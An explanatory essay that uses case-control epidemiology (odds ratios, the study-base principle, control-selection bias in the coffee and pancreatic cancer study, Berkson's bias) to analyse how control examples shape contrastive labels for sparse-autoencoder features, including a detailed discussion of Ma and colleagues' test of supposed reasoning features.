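# Choosing Control Examples for Contrastive Explanations of Model Features

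## Feature labels and the logic of a case-control study

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output through layers of numbers. Each number is the activation of one unit, and interpretability researchers try to find out which inputs raise a given unit's activation. A contrastive explanation identifies something that inputs with high activation have and similar inputs with low activation lack. The explanation depends heavily on which similar inputs the researcher picks. Epidemiologists have faced a similar choice for most of a century, because they compare sick people with healthy people and have to decide which healthy people to use.

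A unit whose activation someone wants to explain is a feature. Some features are neurons, the units of the network itself. Many neurons fire in contexts that have little to do with each other, which makes them hard to describe in a phrase, and researchers therefore often work with a substitute, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few active parts out of many possible ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the usual recipe. An encoder maps the model's activations x to a much longer list of units and sets negative values to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

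x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly unit i fires, dᵢ is the direction it contributes, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f values, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero on any given input. These units are the SAE's latents, and each latent is a feature in the sense used here.

### How a feature gets its label

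An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers have another model describe them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this. They ran a language model over ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they took 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it fired and marked the tokens responsible. A second language model, the explainer, then wrote a concise description of the pattern, called the label. At their prices, a million labels cost about 200 dollars. For images the steps are the same, but the explainer is a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text.

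An early write-up of this pipeline by the research group EleutherAI, from July 2024, shows what an explainer receives. One latent fires on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", each in a different sentence, and most readers would guess at once that it responds to idioms.

The same write-up treats a label as a classifier, so someone given the label should be able to tell which texts activate the feature and which do not. A label can fail at this by being too broad or too narrow. For example, if a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers many texts that don't activate the feature. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". Activating examples can show that the second label is too narrow, since some of them won't fit it, but they can't show that the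 first is too broad, since all of them fit it.

Recent work still writes labels mostly from activating examples and uses other inputs only to test those labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of a latent's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The scoring stage then adds 50 random inactive examples and up to 50 harder ones on which a similar latent fires. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a filter in which a judge model rates how consistent a feature's marked passages are with each other on a scale of 1 to 5, again using only activating examples.

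### What activating examples leave out

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) illustrates the problem using a neuron that responds to cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the neuron's strongest images show a cat. An explainer that looks for what these images share finds the cat, the most eye-catching thing in them, and labels the neuron "cat". Nothing in the images contradicts this label. Images of cats on sofas or in gardens would contradict it, because the neuron doesn't respond to them, but the explainer is never given any.

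The researchers also found the pattern in a real latent. Labelling methods that rely on the top images labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Nearly all the top images contain a spider, but the fifth-strongest shows a web with no spider. When they generated new pictures from the candidate labels and measured the response, pictures of spider webs activated the latent strongly, but pictures made from the spider labels did not.

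In medicine, a report that describes patients without a comparison group is called a case series. Suppose a doctor writes up twenty people with lung cancer and notes that eighteen of them drink coffee. The reader can't tell whether coffee is linked to lung cancer without knowing how common coffee drinking is among people who don't have the disease. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide to clinical research, states that researchers cannot assess any association between an exposure and a disease without a comparison group. *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews* adds that a case series yields neither a risk nor a ratio of risks. A feature label written from activating examples alone has the same limitation. It is often a good hypothesis, but that evidence cannot distinguish a cause of the activation from something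 that is merely common.

Adding a comparison seems to help. Bouanani and colleagues gave vision-language models nine images that activate a feature, either alone or with nine similar images that barely activate it, and asked for three labels. Over 200 features, the activating images alone produced 390 distinct labels out of 600, and the two sets together produced 529. Distinct labels can still be wrong, so their other measurement matters more. They had a separate image-text model score each label against new images, then checked how well the scores tracked the feature's real activations. Adding the comparison images improved the match significantly for all but one of the explainers they tried, and by over 18% for the explainer that gained most.

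### The case-control design

To find out whether smoking causes lung cancer, a researcher could enrol a large number of healthy people, note who smokes, and wait to see who develops the disease. This is a cohort study. It is slow, and for a rare disease it needs an enormous number of people to produce a useful number of patients. A case-control study starts with the outcome instead. The researcher collects people who already have the disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), then looks back to see how many in each group had the exposure, here smoking. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* (Kerr, Greenland and colleagues, 2023) identifies the design's defining feature as selection that depends on whether the outcome has happened. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) traces case-control studies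 of smoking and lung cancer back to 1939 and 1943. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a large one in 1950, and later cohort studies confirmed the link.

The comparison is informative only if the controls show how common the exposure is among people without the disease. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a 2026 primer, says they should represent the background exposure in the population from which the cases arise. Even with good controls, confounding can distort the comparison. Suppose that people who drink a lot of coffee also tend to smoke. Heavy coffee drinking will then be more common among lung-cancer patients than among controls, even if coffee does nothing to the lungs. Smoking is the confounder because it causes the disease and is associated with coffee drinking. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* warns that differences between cases and controls other than the disease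 can hide a true association as well as create a false one.

Sampling people by their outcome has a price, which is that risks become meaningless. An example population from *Case-Control Studies*, a Spanish-language paper of 2025, makes this easy to see. It has 300,000 inhabitants:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Healthy | 60,000 | 190,000 |

The risk of disease is 40% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers, a ratio of 8. If a researcher samples every diseased person but only one in five healthy people, the sample includes 12,000 healthy smokers and 38,000 healthy non-smokers. The risks computed from this sample are 77% for smokers and 21% for non-smokers, a ratio of 3.7. All three numbers are wrong, and the size of the errors depends on the sampling fraction.

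The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of a property are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. Among the diseased, the odds of smoking are 40,000 to 10,000, or 4. Among the healthy in the full population, they are 60,000 to 190,000, or about 0.32. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 12.7. In the sample, the odds among the healthy are 12,000 to 38,000, which is the same ratio, so the odds ratio is still 12.7.

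Let a and b be the numbers of exposed and unexposed cases, and c and d the numbers of exposed and unexposed people without the disease. The population odds ratio is ad/bc. If the researcher keeps a fraction s of the people without the disease, c becomes sc and d becomes sd, so the odds ratio becomes a·sd / (b·sc), and s cancels. The risk among the exposed changes from a/(a + c) to a/(a + sc), which still depends on s. The cancellation requires that the selection of controls not depend on exposure, as Kerr and colleagues state explicitly. If healthy smokers are easier to recruit than healthy non-smokers, c and d shrink by different fractions and the odds ratio is biased.

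An odds ratio is not a risk ratio, as the 12.7 against 8 shows, but the two are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, use risks of 1% and 2.5%, which give a risk ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 2.54. The odds ratio also depends on how researchers draw the controls. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, uses an invented cohort of 40,000 people in which exposure doubles the risk from 15% to 30%. Controls drawn from those who stayed healthy give an odds ratio of 2.43. Controls drawn from everyone at the start, future cases included, give exactly 2.00, the risk ratio. Controls drawn in proportion to time at risk give 2.18, the ratio of disease rates. These distinctions hardly matter for SAE latents. Paulo and colleagues put activating contexts at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a latent, so activation is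 like a very rare disease, and it makes little difference whether the controls come from all texts or only from the non-activating ones.

### The carton neuron with random controls

The carton neuron can be studied with a case-control design, illustrated here with invented numbers. A researcher takes the 100 images that activate the neuron most and 100 other images chosen at random from the same dataset, then counts how many in each group show a carton and how many show a cat.

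| Candidate concept | Activating images with it | Control images with it | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carton | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 | (95 × 98) / (5 × 2) = 931 |
| Cat | 60 of 100 | 3 of 100 | (60 × 97) / (40 × 3) = 48.5 |

By assumption, the neuron responds only to cartons and occasionally to things that resemble them. Yet both concepts look like causes, because both odds ratios are very large by the standards of epidemiology. The cat's odds ratio of 48.5 is due entirely to cats tending to appear with cartons.

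Choosing the larger number would give the right answer here, but it would be a weak rule for anyone who has to label a feature without knowing what it represents.

The odds ratio of 931 depends on two cells with only 2 and 5 images, and one more carton among the controls would lower it to 614. An explainer looks for what is common in one set and rare in the other, and both concepts qualify, because it does not compute odds ratios. If it recognises cats more reliably than half-hidden cartons, the gap between the two concepts narrows or even reverses.

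Comparing cats in cartons with cats elsewhere would settle the matter, but the random controls contain only three cats. EleutherAI ran into the same limit with text, where randomly drawn counterexamples are a weak signal of whether a label is precise enough. A researcher can instead pick controls that resemble the activating images, for instance by requiring each one to contain a cat. Epidemiologists call this matching. Cats are then about as common among the controls as among the activating images, so the odds ratio for "cat" falls towards 1.

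The correspondence between the two fields runs as follows.

| Epidemiology | Feature labelling | For the carton neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome (disease) | Strong activation | The neuron fires |
| Case | Activating example | One of the 100 top images |
| Control | Control example | An image that barely activates the neuron |
| Exposure | Candidate concept | Carton, cat |
| Confounding | A property looks like a cause because it accompanies the true concept | Cats sit in cartons |
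| Odds ratio | Odds of a concept among activating examples, divided by its odds among controls | 931 and 48.5 |
| Case series | Labelling from activating examples alone | Top images only, label "cat" |
| Source population | The dataset that supplies the examples | The image collection |
| Control-source bias | Controls come from a different dataset than the activating examples | Photographs against drawings |
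| Matching | Choice of hard negatives, controls that closely resemble the activating examples | Cats outside cartons |
| Overmatching | Matching on a property that belongs to, follows from or stands in for the concept itself | Controls that all show cardboard |
| Confounding by indication | The situation that prompted a behaviour, and not the behaviour, explains the activation | No counterpart |

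### Where the analogy breaks

A feature is a deterministic function of its input, so the same image always gives the same activation, whereas two people can smoke the same amount for the same number of years and only one of them gets cancer. Whatever made the feature fire is somewhere in the image, so in principle there are no unmeasured exposures, although the explainer may see less of the input than the network did. Paulo and colleagues ran their model on stretches of 256 tokens but showed the explainer only 32, and they expect their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts.

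Epidemiologists rarely know the disease status of a whole population, but someone who labels features can record every activation in a dataset. Labeling therefore most resembles a nested case-control study, where researchers draw cases and controls from a cohort they have already followed. In principle, one could calculate risks, such as the share of all carton images that activate the neuron. Measuring the exposure takes more work, because a person or a model has to look at each image and decide whether it shows a carton, so sampling on the outcome still makes sense. If a latent fires in fewer than one context in 10,000, then 10,000 random contexts would contain fewer than one activating example on average. A full scan also only shows how features behave on that dataset. In one large SAE that Paulo and colleagues examined, 15% of latents never fired on their ten million tokens, but only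 1% never fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

A larger difference, and a disadvantage for labelling, is that the exposures aren't fixed in advance. An epidemiologist puts smoking on the questionnaire before collecting answers, whereas an explainer searches an open list of concepts and reports whichever stand out. With enough concepts to choose from, some will separate two small sets of images by chance, and nobody counts how many the explainer considered and dropped. The explainer can also miss the right concept because it has no good word for it. When Bouanani and colleagues moved from everyday photographs to skin lesions, their usual explainers mostly produced generic, non-medical labels, and the researchers switched to a stronger model.

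Finally, researchers can edit a model's inputs and rerun it, whereas they can't ethically assign people to smoke for thirty years. EleutherAI edited inputs to check whether some latents respond to a single token regardless of context. They put an activating token among 19 random ones, ran the sequence through the model, and measured how often the latent still fired. Researchers can also intervene on the feature itself. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares several kinds of evidence about image features: the top images alone, the top images with the lowest-activation images, and the top images with reconstructions in which the feature is turned up or down. A model then uses this evidence to predict which of two new images activates the feature more.

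Experiments of this sort give stronger evidence than any comparison of existing inputs, but controls are still useful, mainly because an experiment needs a hypothesis. Someone has to suspect that the carton matters before they can paint it out, and that suspicion usually comes from comparing activating examples with controls. For some features, though, comparing inputs is the wrong method. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate it, so no set of controls will yield a good label for it.

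### Why this rather than that

Even a perfect comparison answers a narrower question than "what does this feature respond to?" In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that many requests for an explanation have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the second half, which he calls the foil, helps determine the right answer. In his example, a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. The government's failure to build up food reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. Both were causes of the same famine, but each explains it against only one of the two foils.

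Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite a difference between the event and the foil, namely a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but if both men had it, something else must explain the contrast. David Lewis's rival account requires only a cause of the event that would not have caused the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that this requirement is too weak. Smith's syphilis would never have given Jones paresis, so it would pass Lewis's test even if both men had syphilis.

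Labelling with controls follows Lipton's version, so a concept that activating and control examples share drops out of the label whether or not the feature depends on it. Likewise, when both men had syphilis, it drops out of the explanation but is still a cause of Smith's paresis. A neuron that fires only when a cat and a carton appear together will be labelled "cat" if the controls are empty cartons, "carton" if they are cats on sofas, and probably "cat in a carton" if they are random images. Each label is correct for its own controls, but the first two would badly mislead a reader who did not know what the controls were. A milder case occurs in the experiments of Bouanani and colleagues, where one feature's activating images showed women in varied settings, its controls showed mostly men, and the labels centred on women. If the controls had been landscapes, "people" would have separated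 the two sets just as well.

Lipton does not regard this dependence on a foil as a defect, because a foil holds fixed everything the two instances share, including similarities nobody has noticed, and so turns a question too open to answer into one with an answer. He treats Jones as a stand-in for Smith as he would have been without the disease, which no one can observe. The ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself. Researchers studying a feature can come close to this by removing the carton from the image and leaving the cat where it is. A control example from the dataset is easier to obtain than that edited image, and is a good substitute to the extent that it differs from the activating example in the carton and little else. Lipton concedes that real pairs seldom differ in only one respect, and he leaves open what an explanation should cite when they differ in several.

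## The population from which controls are drawn

Painting the carton out of an image produces a control from the same source as the original. A researcher who instead searches a dataset for controls may draw them from a source that differs from that of the activating examples in ways unrelated to cartons.

Epidemiologists have a rule for choosing controls, which *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) calls the study-base principle. Cases and controls should both represent the study base, which is the group of people who would have become cases in the study if they had developed the disease. If a study recruits its patients at one hospital in Boston, a healthy man in Chicago should not be a control, even if he resembles some patient in age, income and habits, because the researchers would not have enrolled him as a case if he had fallen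 ill.

The simplest way to satisfy the principle is to sample controls at random from the population the cases came from. A researcher who starts with a defined population, such as all residents of a county in a given year, can do this easily but may struggle to find every case. A researcher who starts with the patients of one hospital has all the cases by definition, but has to work out who else would have gone to that hospital. In a study of male infertility, for example, infertile men become cases only if they are trying to have children and seek help. If the controls include men who would never have sought help, anything associated with seeing doctors can look like a cause of infertility.

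The base doesn't have to resemble the general population. A study restricted to men can establish an association among men. Researchers may also exclude any group, as long as they exclude it from both cases and controls. Wacholder and colleagues criticise a design that excluded controls who had moved house since the matched patient's diagnosis but didn't apply the same restriction to patients. This could make any exposure associated with moving house look more or less harmful than it is.

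### Coffee and cancer of the pancreas

In March 1981, researchers at the Harvard School of Public Health reported an association between coffee and pancreatic cancer that made news across the United States. For *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas*, MacMahon, Yen and colleagues (1981) asked 369 patients with pancreatic cancer and 644 other patients about tobacco, alcohol, tea and coffee. After adjustment for smoking, drinking up to two cups of coffee a day was associated with 1.8 times the risk, and drinking three or more cups with 2.7 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). According to The Epi Monitor's *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, an interview with MacMahon from that spring, the researchers estimated that coffee might account for up to half of all pancreatic cancer.

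The controls were patients whom the same physicians had admitted to hospital. They had reached the same doctors as the cases, so the choice seems sensible under the study-base principle, but doctors who treat pancreatic cancer also treat many other gut disorders. In the second part of *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies*, Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992) point out that some of the controls had conditions that coffee causes, or that doctors treat by taking patients off coffee. Controls whose conditions were caused by coffee would drink more of it than the study base, which would hide a real association. Those who had given up coffee would drink less than the base and create a false association. Critics of the study suspected that this second group was larger.

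The size of such a bias follows from the algebra of the odds ratio, with a, b, c and d as before. If the researchers sample a fraction s₁ of the exposed people without the disease and a different fraction s₀ of the unexposed, the fractions no longer cancel, and the study gives

observed odds ratio = (a·s₀d) / (b·s₁c) = true odds ratio × s₀/s₁

The crude odds ratio in the coffee data was 2.75. For control selection alone to produce that ratio, coffee drinkers would have to be about 36% as likely as non-drinkers to be chosen as controls.

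MacMahon defended his controls in the interview, saying that the association persisted without the gastrointestinal patients, although he conceded that the relative risks went down. He also argued that pancreatic cancer begins with gut symptoms, so patients with gut disorders might be better controls because they are more like the cases. The study's interviewers had also asked about patients' coffee drinking before their current illness. This helps only if the controls' stomach trouble was recent, since someone who has had an ulcer on and off for ten years may have cut down on coffee long before the admission that put them in the study.

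In *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, Gustafson and McCandless (2010) tested whether the choice of controls could explain the result. They first assumed that coffee drinkers had much lower odds of entering the study, by the same factor for cases and controls. The odds ratio barely changed, from 2.75 to 2.73, but this only weakly supports the choice of controls, because a factor that reduces both groups alike almost cancels out. They then assumed that nearly every cancer patient entered the study, so that the distortion came from the controls. The odds ratio fell to 2.12, with an interval from 1.28 to 3.66. They based the strength of the distortion on data about coffee and chronic illness that MacMahon's group had cited in its own defence, but stomach patients may well avoid coffee more than the chronically ill in general.

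Later research mostly found no association. The same group published further data in *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)* (Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues, 1986) and reported a slight increase in risk at the heaviest consumption. In *Coffee and pancreatic cancer risk among never‐smokers*, Zhou, Kuan and colleagues (2018) followed 309,797 British women, all never-smokers, for a median of 13.7 years, and 962 of them developed the disease. The review *Environmental Risk Factors of Pancreatic Cancer* gives the study's relative risk for five or more cups a day as 0.87, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.18. Like Gustafson and McCandless, I think the controls probably inflated the original association, but chance, errors in reported coffee drinking and leftover confounding may also have contributed. Textbooks often attribute it to control selection alone.

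### Berkson's bias

Hospital controls can mislead even when the exposure does not cause their illness. This problem is named after Berkson, who described it in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains that hospitals admit people with different conditions at different rates, so the mix of conditions in a hospital differs from the mix in the population it serves.

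Wacholder and colleagues mention that diabetics with heart disease are more likely to be in hospital than other people with heart disease. This can produce a false result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of people in an area have diabetes, and heart disease is equally common with and without it (in reality it isn't). The hospital admits 60% of heart patients who have diabetes and 20% of those who don't. Of every 1,000 people with heart disease, 100 have diabetes. The hospital admits 60 of them and 180 of the other 900, so diabetics are 60 of its 240 heart patients, or 25%. A researcher who uses these patients as controls for a disease unrelated to diabetes will find diabetes in 10% of the cases and 25% of the controls. The odds ratio is (10 × 75) / (90 × 25) = 0.33, which wrongly suggests that diabetes protects people from the disease.

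*A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) finds that many biases with separate names share the same structure. In each case, the researcher looks only at people who share some property, such as being in the study, and both the exposure (or a cause of it) and the outcome (or a cause of it) affect that property. The exposure and outcome then become associated within the selected group, even if neither influences the other. Hospital admission is one such property. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, a 2026 study of shoulder injuries, examines what happens when researchers accept only people who have had a scan as controls.

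### Corpora have admission rules too

The way a collection of texts or images is assembled also affects what is common in it. Editors cut hesitations from articles, filters remove short pages, and a dataset of mathematics problems contains few recipes. Just as patients with stomach trouble drink little coffee for reasons unrelated to pancreatic cancer, edited web pages contain few sentences that begin with "Wait" for reasons unrelated to whether their writers were reasoning.

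The carton neuron illustrates how this affects a label. Suppose the 100 activating images come from a collection of photographs, nearly all in colour, and the researcher draws 100 random controls from either the same collection or a collection of line drawings. The numbers are again invented.

| Candidate concept | Activating photographs | Controls: photographs | Odds ratio | Controls: drawings | Odds ratio |
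| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carton | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 931 | 2 of 100 | 931 |
| Colour | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 1 | 3 of 100 | 1,584 |

If the controls are drawings, colour separates the two groups better than the presence of cartons does, even though colour doesn't affect the neuron's activation. Shadows, camera blur and cluttered backgrounds would separate them nearly as well. Using 10,000 drawings wouldn't help, because a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias caused by using drawings as controls.

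Epidemiologists sometimes take controls from outside the study base. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of a study of blood groups in which all the cases are men. Women could serve as controls if blood groups are equally common in both sexes. The researcher has to check this assumption separately for each exposure, which is feasible with a thirty-item questionnaire. With an explainer, the assumption would have to hold for every concept that might appear in an explanation, so a second corpus could supply controls only if it were practically equivalent to the first.

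Wacholder and colleagues recommend drawing hospital controls from patients with many different diseases, so that no single disease can distort the comparison much if it turns out to be related to the exposure. A researcher who can't sample from the original corpus could likewise mix controls from several others. This would reduce the effect of each corpus's peculiarities, but the mixture would still lack anything missing from all of them. For example, if all the activating texts are reasoning traces by one model, a mixture of news, fiction and code contains almost nothing in that model's style.

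### One neuron in several corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described a related problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before sparse autoencoders became popular. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, and collected the sentences in each of several datasets that most strongly activated a given neuron. The top sentences within one dataset often shared a pattern clear enough to name, but the same neuron often showed a different pattern in another dataset. They attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of the model's internal space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They advised testing a hypothesis about a neuron on more than one dataset.

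Choosing controls perfectly does not solve this problem. If activating examples and controls both come from Wikipedia, the comparison is fair, but the label describes only what the neuron does on Wikipedia. Wacholder and colleagues make the corresponding point about narrow study bases, in which a researcher can miss that an association is stronger in some groups than in others. The corpus also limits which SAE latents can be labelled. Some latents never activated on the ten million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, so nobody could have labelled them from that corpus alone.

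### Reasoning traces against web text

The most thorough test of a mismatched source concerns reasoning. Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several research groups have looked for the SAE latents behind this behaviour. They run the model on reasoning traces and on ordinary text, and keep the latents that fire more on the traces. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, asked what such latents respond to. The paper appeared in January 2026 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML, under the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

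A labeller starts from a feature and compares texts that do and don't activate it. Here the researcher works in the opposite direction, starting from two kinds of text and looking for features that distinguish them. The odds ratio ad/bc is the same in either direction, and so is the problem of drawing the texts from different sources. If reasoning traces and web text differ in something other than reasoning, such as topic, tone or punctuation, features that respond to that difference will look like reasoning features.

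Ma and colleagues first reproduced the usual method. Their reasoning texts came from s1K, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and from a broader set of 6,000 questions and answers called General Inquiry. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded the highest activation of every latent in every text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d:

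d = (mean activation on reasoning text − mean activation on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. The 100 highest-ranked latents became the candidates. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, the layer and the reasoning dataset. By the usual conventions these are medium to large effects, but activations on the two kinds of text still overlap considerably. In one run with a slightly different ranking, a typical candidate activated more on a random reasoning text than on a random web text only about two-thirds of the time.

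The researchers next tested each candidate by token injection. They found the tokens on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning corpus and inserted a few of them into web text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced existing words with them. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, with and without the words that usually precede them. If a candidate responds to reasoning, these insertions shouldn't change its activation much. The researchers measured the change with Cohen's d and classified each candidate by the kind of insertion that had the largest effect.

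The main experiments cover three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models from Google and one layer of a DeepSeek model. Each layer is tested with both reasoning datasets, which makes 14 configurations and 1,400 candidates. A latent selected with both datasets counts twice.

| Effect of injected tokens | Cohen's d | Candidates out of 1,400 | Range per configuration, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
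| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 23 to 66 |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 6 to 16 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 14 to 25 |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) | 10 to 55 |

The headline figure, that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to a few injected tokens, includes small effects. Between 23% and 66% of candidates show large effects. Eight more configurations, six with other models and two with other ways of ranking the latents, bring the total to 22 and widen the overall range to 43–96%. The two Gemma 2 models were the least sensitive to injected tokens.

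Injection also raised absolute activations. In the configuration with the fewest token-sensitive candidates, the average activation was 417 on plain web text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injecting three tokens out of 64 almost closed the gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure injection closed only about a third of the gap. A few latents with very high activations dominate the averages.

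The remaining candidates were those that injection hardly affected. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these per configuration, 248 in all, and used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to search for evidence that they did not detect reasoning. Gemini examined each latent's favourite tokens and texts, proposed what the latent might detect, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. Text without reasoning that fit the proposed pattern counted if it activated the latent at more than half its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the argument but changed the style counted if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, and classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else.

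Many of these latents fired on phrases such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", and others fired on the formal tone of "We are given". In one example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine is a false positive because it is written in the chatty style of a reasoning trace.

I find another of their results at least as informative. For the Gemma 3 models, they compared the top 100 latents selected using the mathematics problems with the top 100 selected using the general questions. Both searches were meant to find reasoning and used the same comparison corpus. The lists shared between 11 and 32 latents. If the method had mostly picked out a common reasoning process, the overlap should have been much larger.

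### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might supply cue detectors in the first place. Suppose the model's internal activation h on a reasoning text has two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ stands for a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which recurs in almost every trace. The vector g stands for everything that varies between traces: the phrasing, the order of the steps, the kind of argument. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The SAE has one latent for each direction and chooses activations z₁, …, z_k that minimise

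(squared reconstruction error) + λ·(|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

Because the directions are perpendicular, each activation has its own separate solution. The code takes the true size of the component, subtracts λ/2, and sets the result to zero if the component was smaller than that. The cue is one large component, so it loses λ/2 once. The varied part consists of many small components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and as k grows most of them fall below the threshold and vanish. The theorem bounds what is left. With u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b), the expected squared size of the surviving varied part is at most

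b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

Suppose a = b = 1, so that the cue and the varied part start equally strong, and λ = 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size regardless of k, while the varied part keeps a much smaller share.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size of each component | Share that survives, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.2 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.4% |
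| 400 | 0.05 | 0.007% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations and discard the rest.

They present the theorem as motivation for the experiments, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that. It takes the SAE's directions as given, whereas a real SAE learns them. An even spread over many directions is also close to the worst case for a sparse code. If reasoning came in a few dozen recurring moves, such as splitting into cases or checking a result, training might well give each move its own latent.

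The theorem clarifies how the comparison corpus affects the ranking. A latent for "wait" exists because the word is easy for the SAE to represent, but it ranks at the top because web text rarely uses the word the way reasoning text does. The same latent would show no difference if the comparison texts were full of "wait" but contained no reasoning, and token injection in effect creates such texts.

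### How strict is the test?

Ma and colleagues count a reasoning feature as genuine only if it fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, ignores phrases that merely tend to accompany reasoning, and stays stable when the reasoning is rewritten in another style. They call this definition intentionally strict, but it may be so strict that hardly any feature of any kind would pass. A capable language model gets ten attempts to find three texts that wrongly activate the latent and three that wrongly don't, and most features are imprecise in borderline cases. The experiments tested only supposed reasoning features, and none of the 248 was judged genuine. This result would mean more if the same procedure had passed a few latents for an undisputed concept, such as text in French.

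The objection is weaker against the injection results, which don't depend on the full definition. Injecting a few tokens is enough to raise the activation of most candidates. Reasoning could still contribute, because a latent could respond to "therefore" and respond more strongly when an actual inference follows. The 18% of candidates with small effects are the most likely to behave this way. The statistical evidence for this group is also the least certain, because each candidate's result is the largest of several measured effects.

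The texts may also be too short. Sixty-four tokens are roughly 45 words, which covers only the start of a hard mathematics problem. This length would strongly favor latents that detect how arguments open over those that track the progress of a long argument, which would have little to respond to. Longer passages from the middle of the traces might have produced different candidates.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single latents chosen by differences in activation, in the settings they studied. They note that a latent may mix a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, and that a model may spread its reasoning over many latents or represent it in a way that no single latent captures. They also amplified the top three latents in one model and describe the effect on test scores as minimal or slightly harmful. That seems an understatement, since amplifying one of them cut accuracy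 on a set of graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%, though such a drop is not evidence that the latent represents reasoning.

The experiments show that a contrast between reasoning traces and web text is poor evidence for a reasoning feature. They did not include a second search with better controls, so it remains open whether a contrast within a single source would have found such a feature.

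### What a sound source looks like

The study-base principle is easy to follow for ordinary labelling, because the researcher has already run the model over a corpus to find the activating examples and can draw the controls from the same run. Problems usually arise when someone assembles two datasets to represent a behaviour and its absence. For reasoning, a sounder contrast would take both sides from one model's traces, for example by comparing passages that derive something new with passages that restate the problem or report the answer. Contrasts between good and bad behaviour often have another flaw, which is that the prompts on the bad side instruct the model to misbehave.

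Even when controls come from the same corpus as the activating examples, the sampling method can make the two groups differ. Wacholder and colleagues discuss studies that find controls by dialling random telephone numbers. Every number has the same chance of selection, so a household with two lines has twice the chance of a household with one, although the researcher wants a random sample of people. Similarly, a search for activating examples goes through every token in a corpus, so a novel gets thousands of times as many chances as a short post. If the researcher then picks controls by choosing a random document and a random place in it, posts and novels get equal chances, and "long literary prose" becomes a candidate concept. Drawing random token positions from the whole corpus avoids this.

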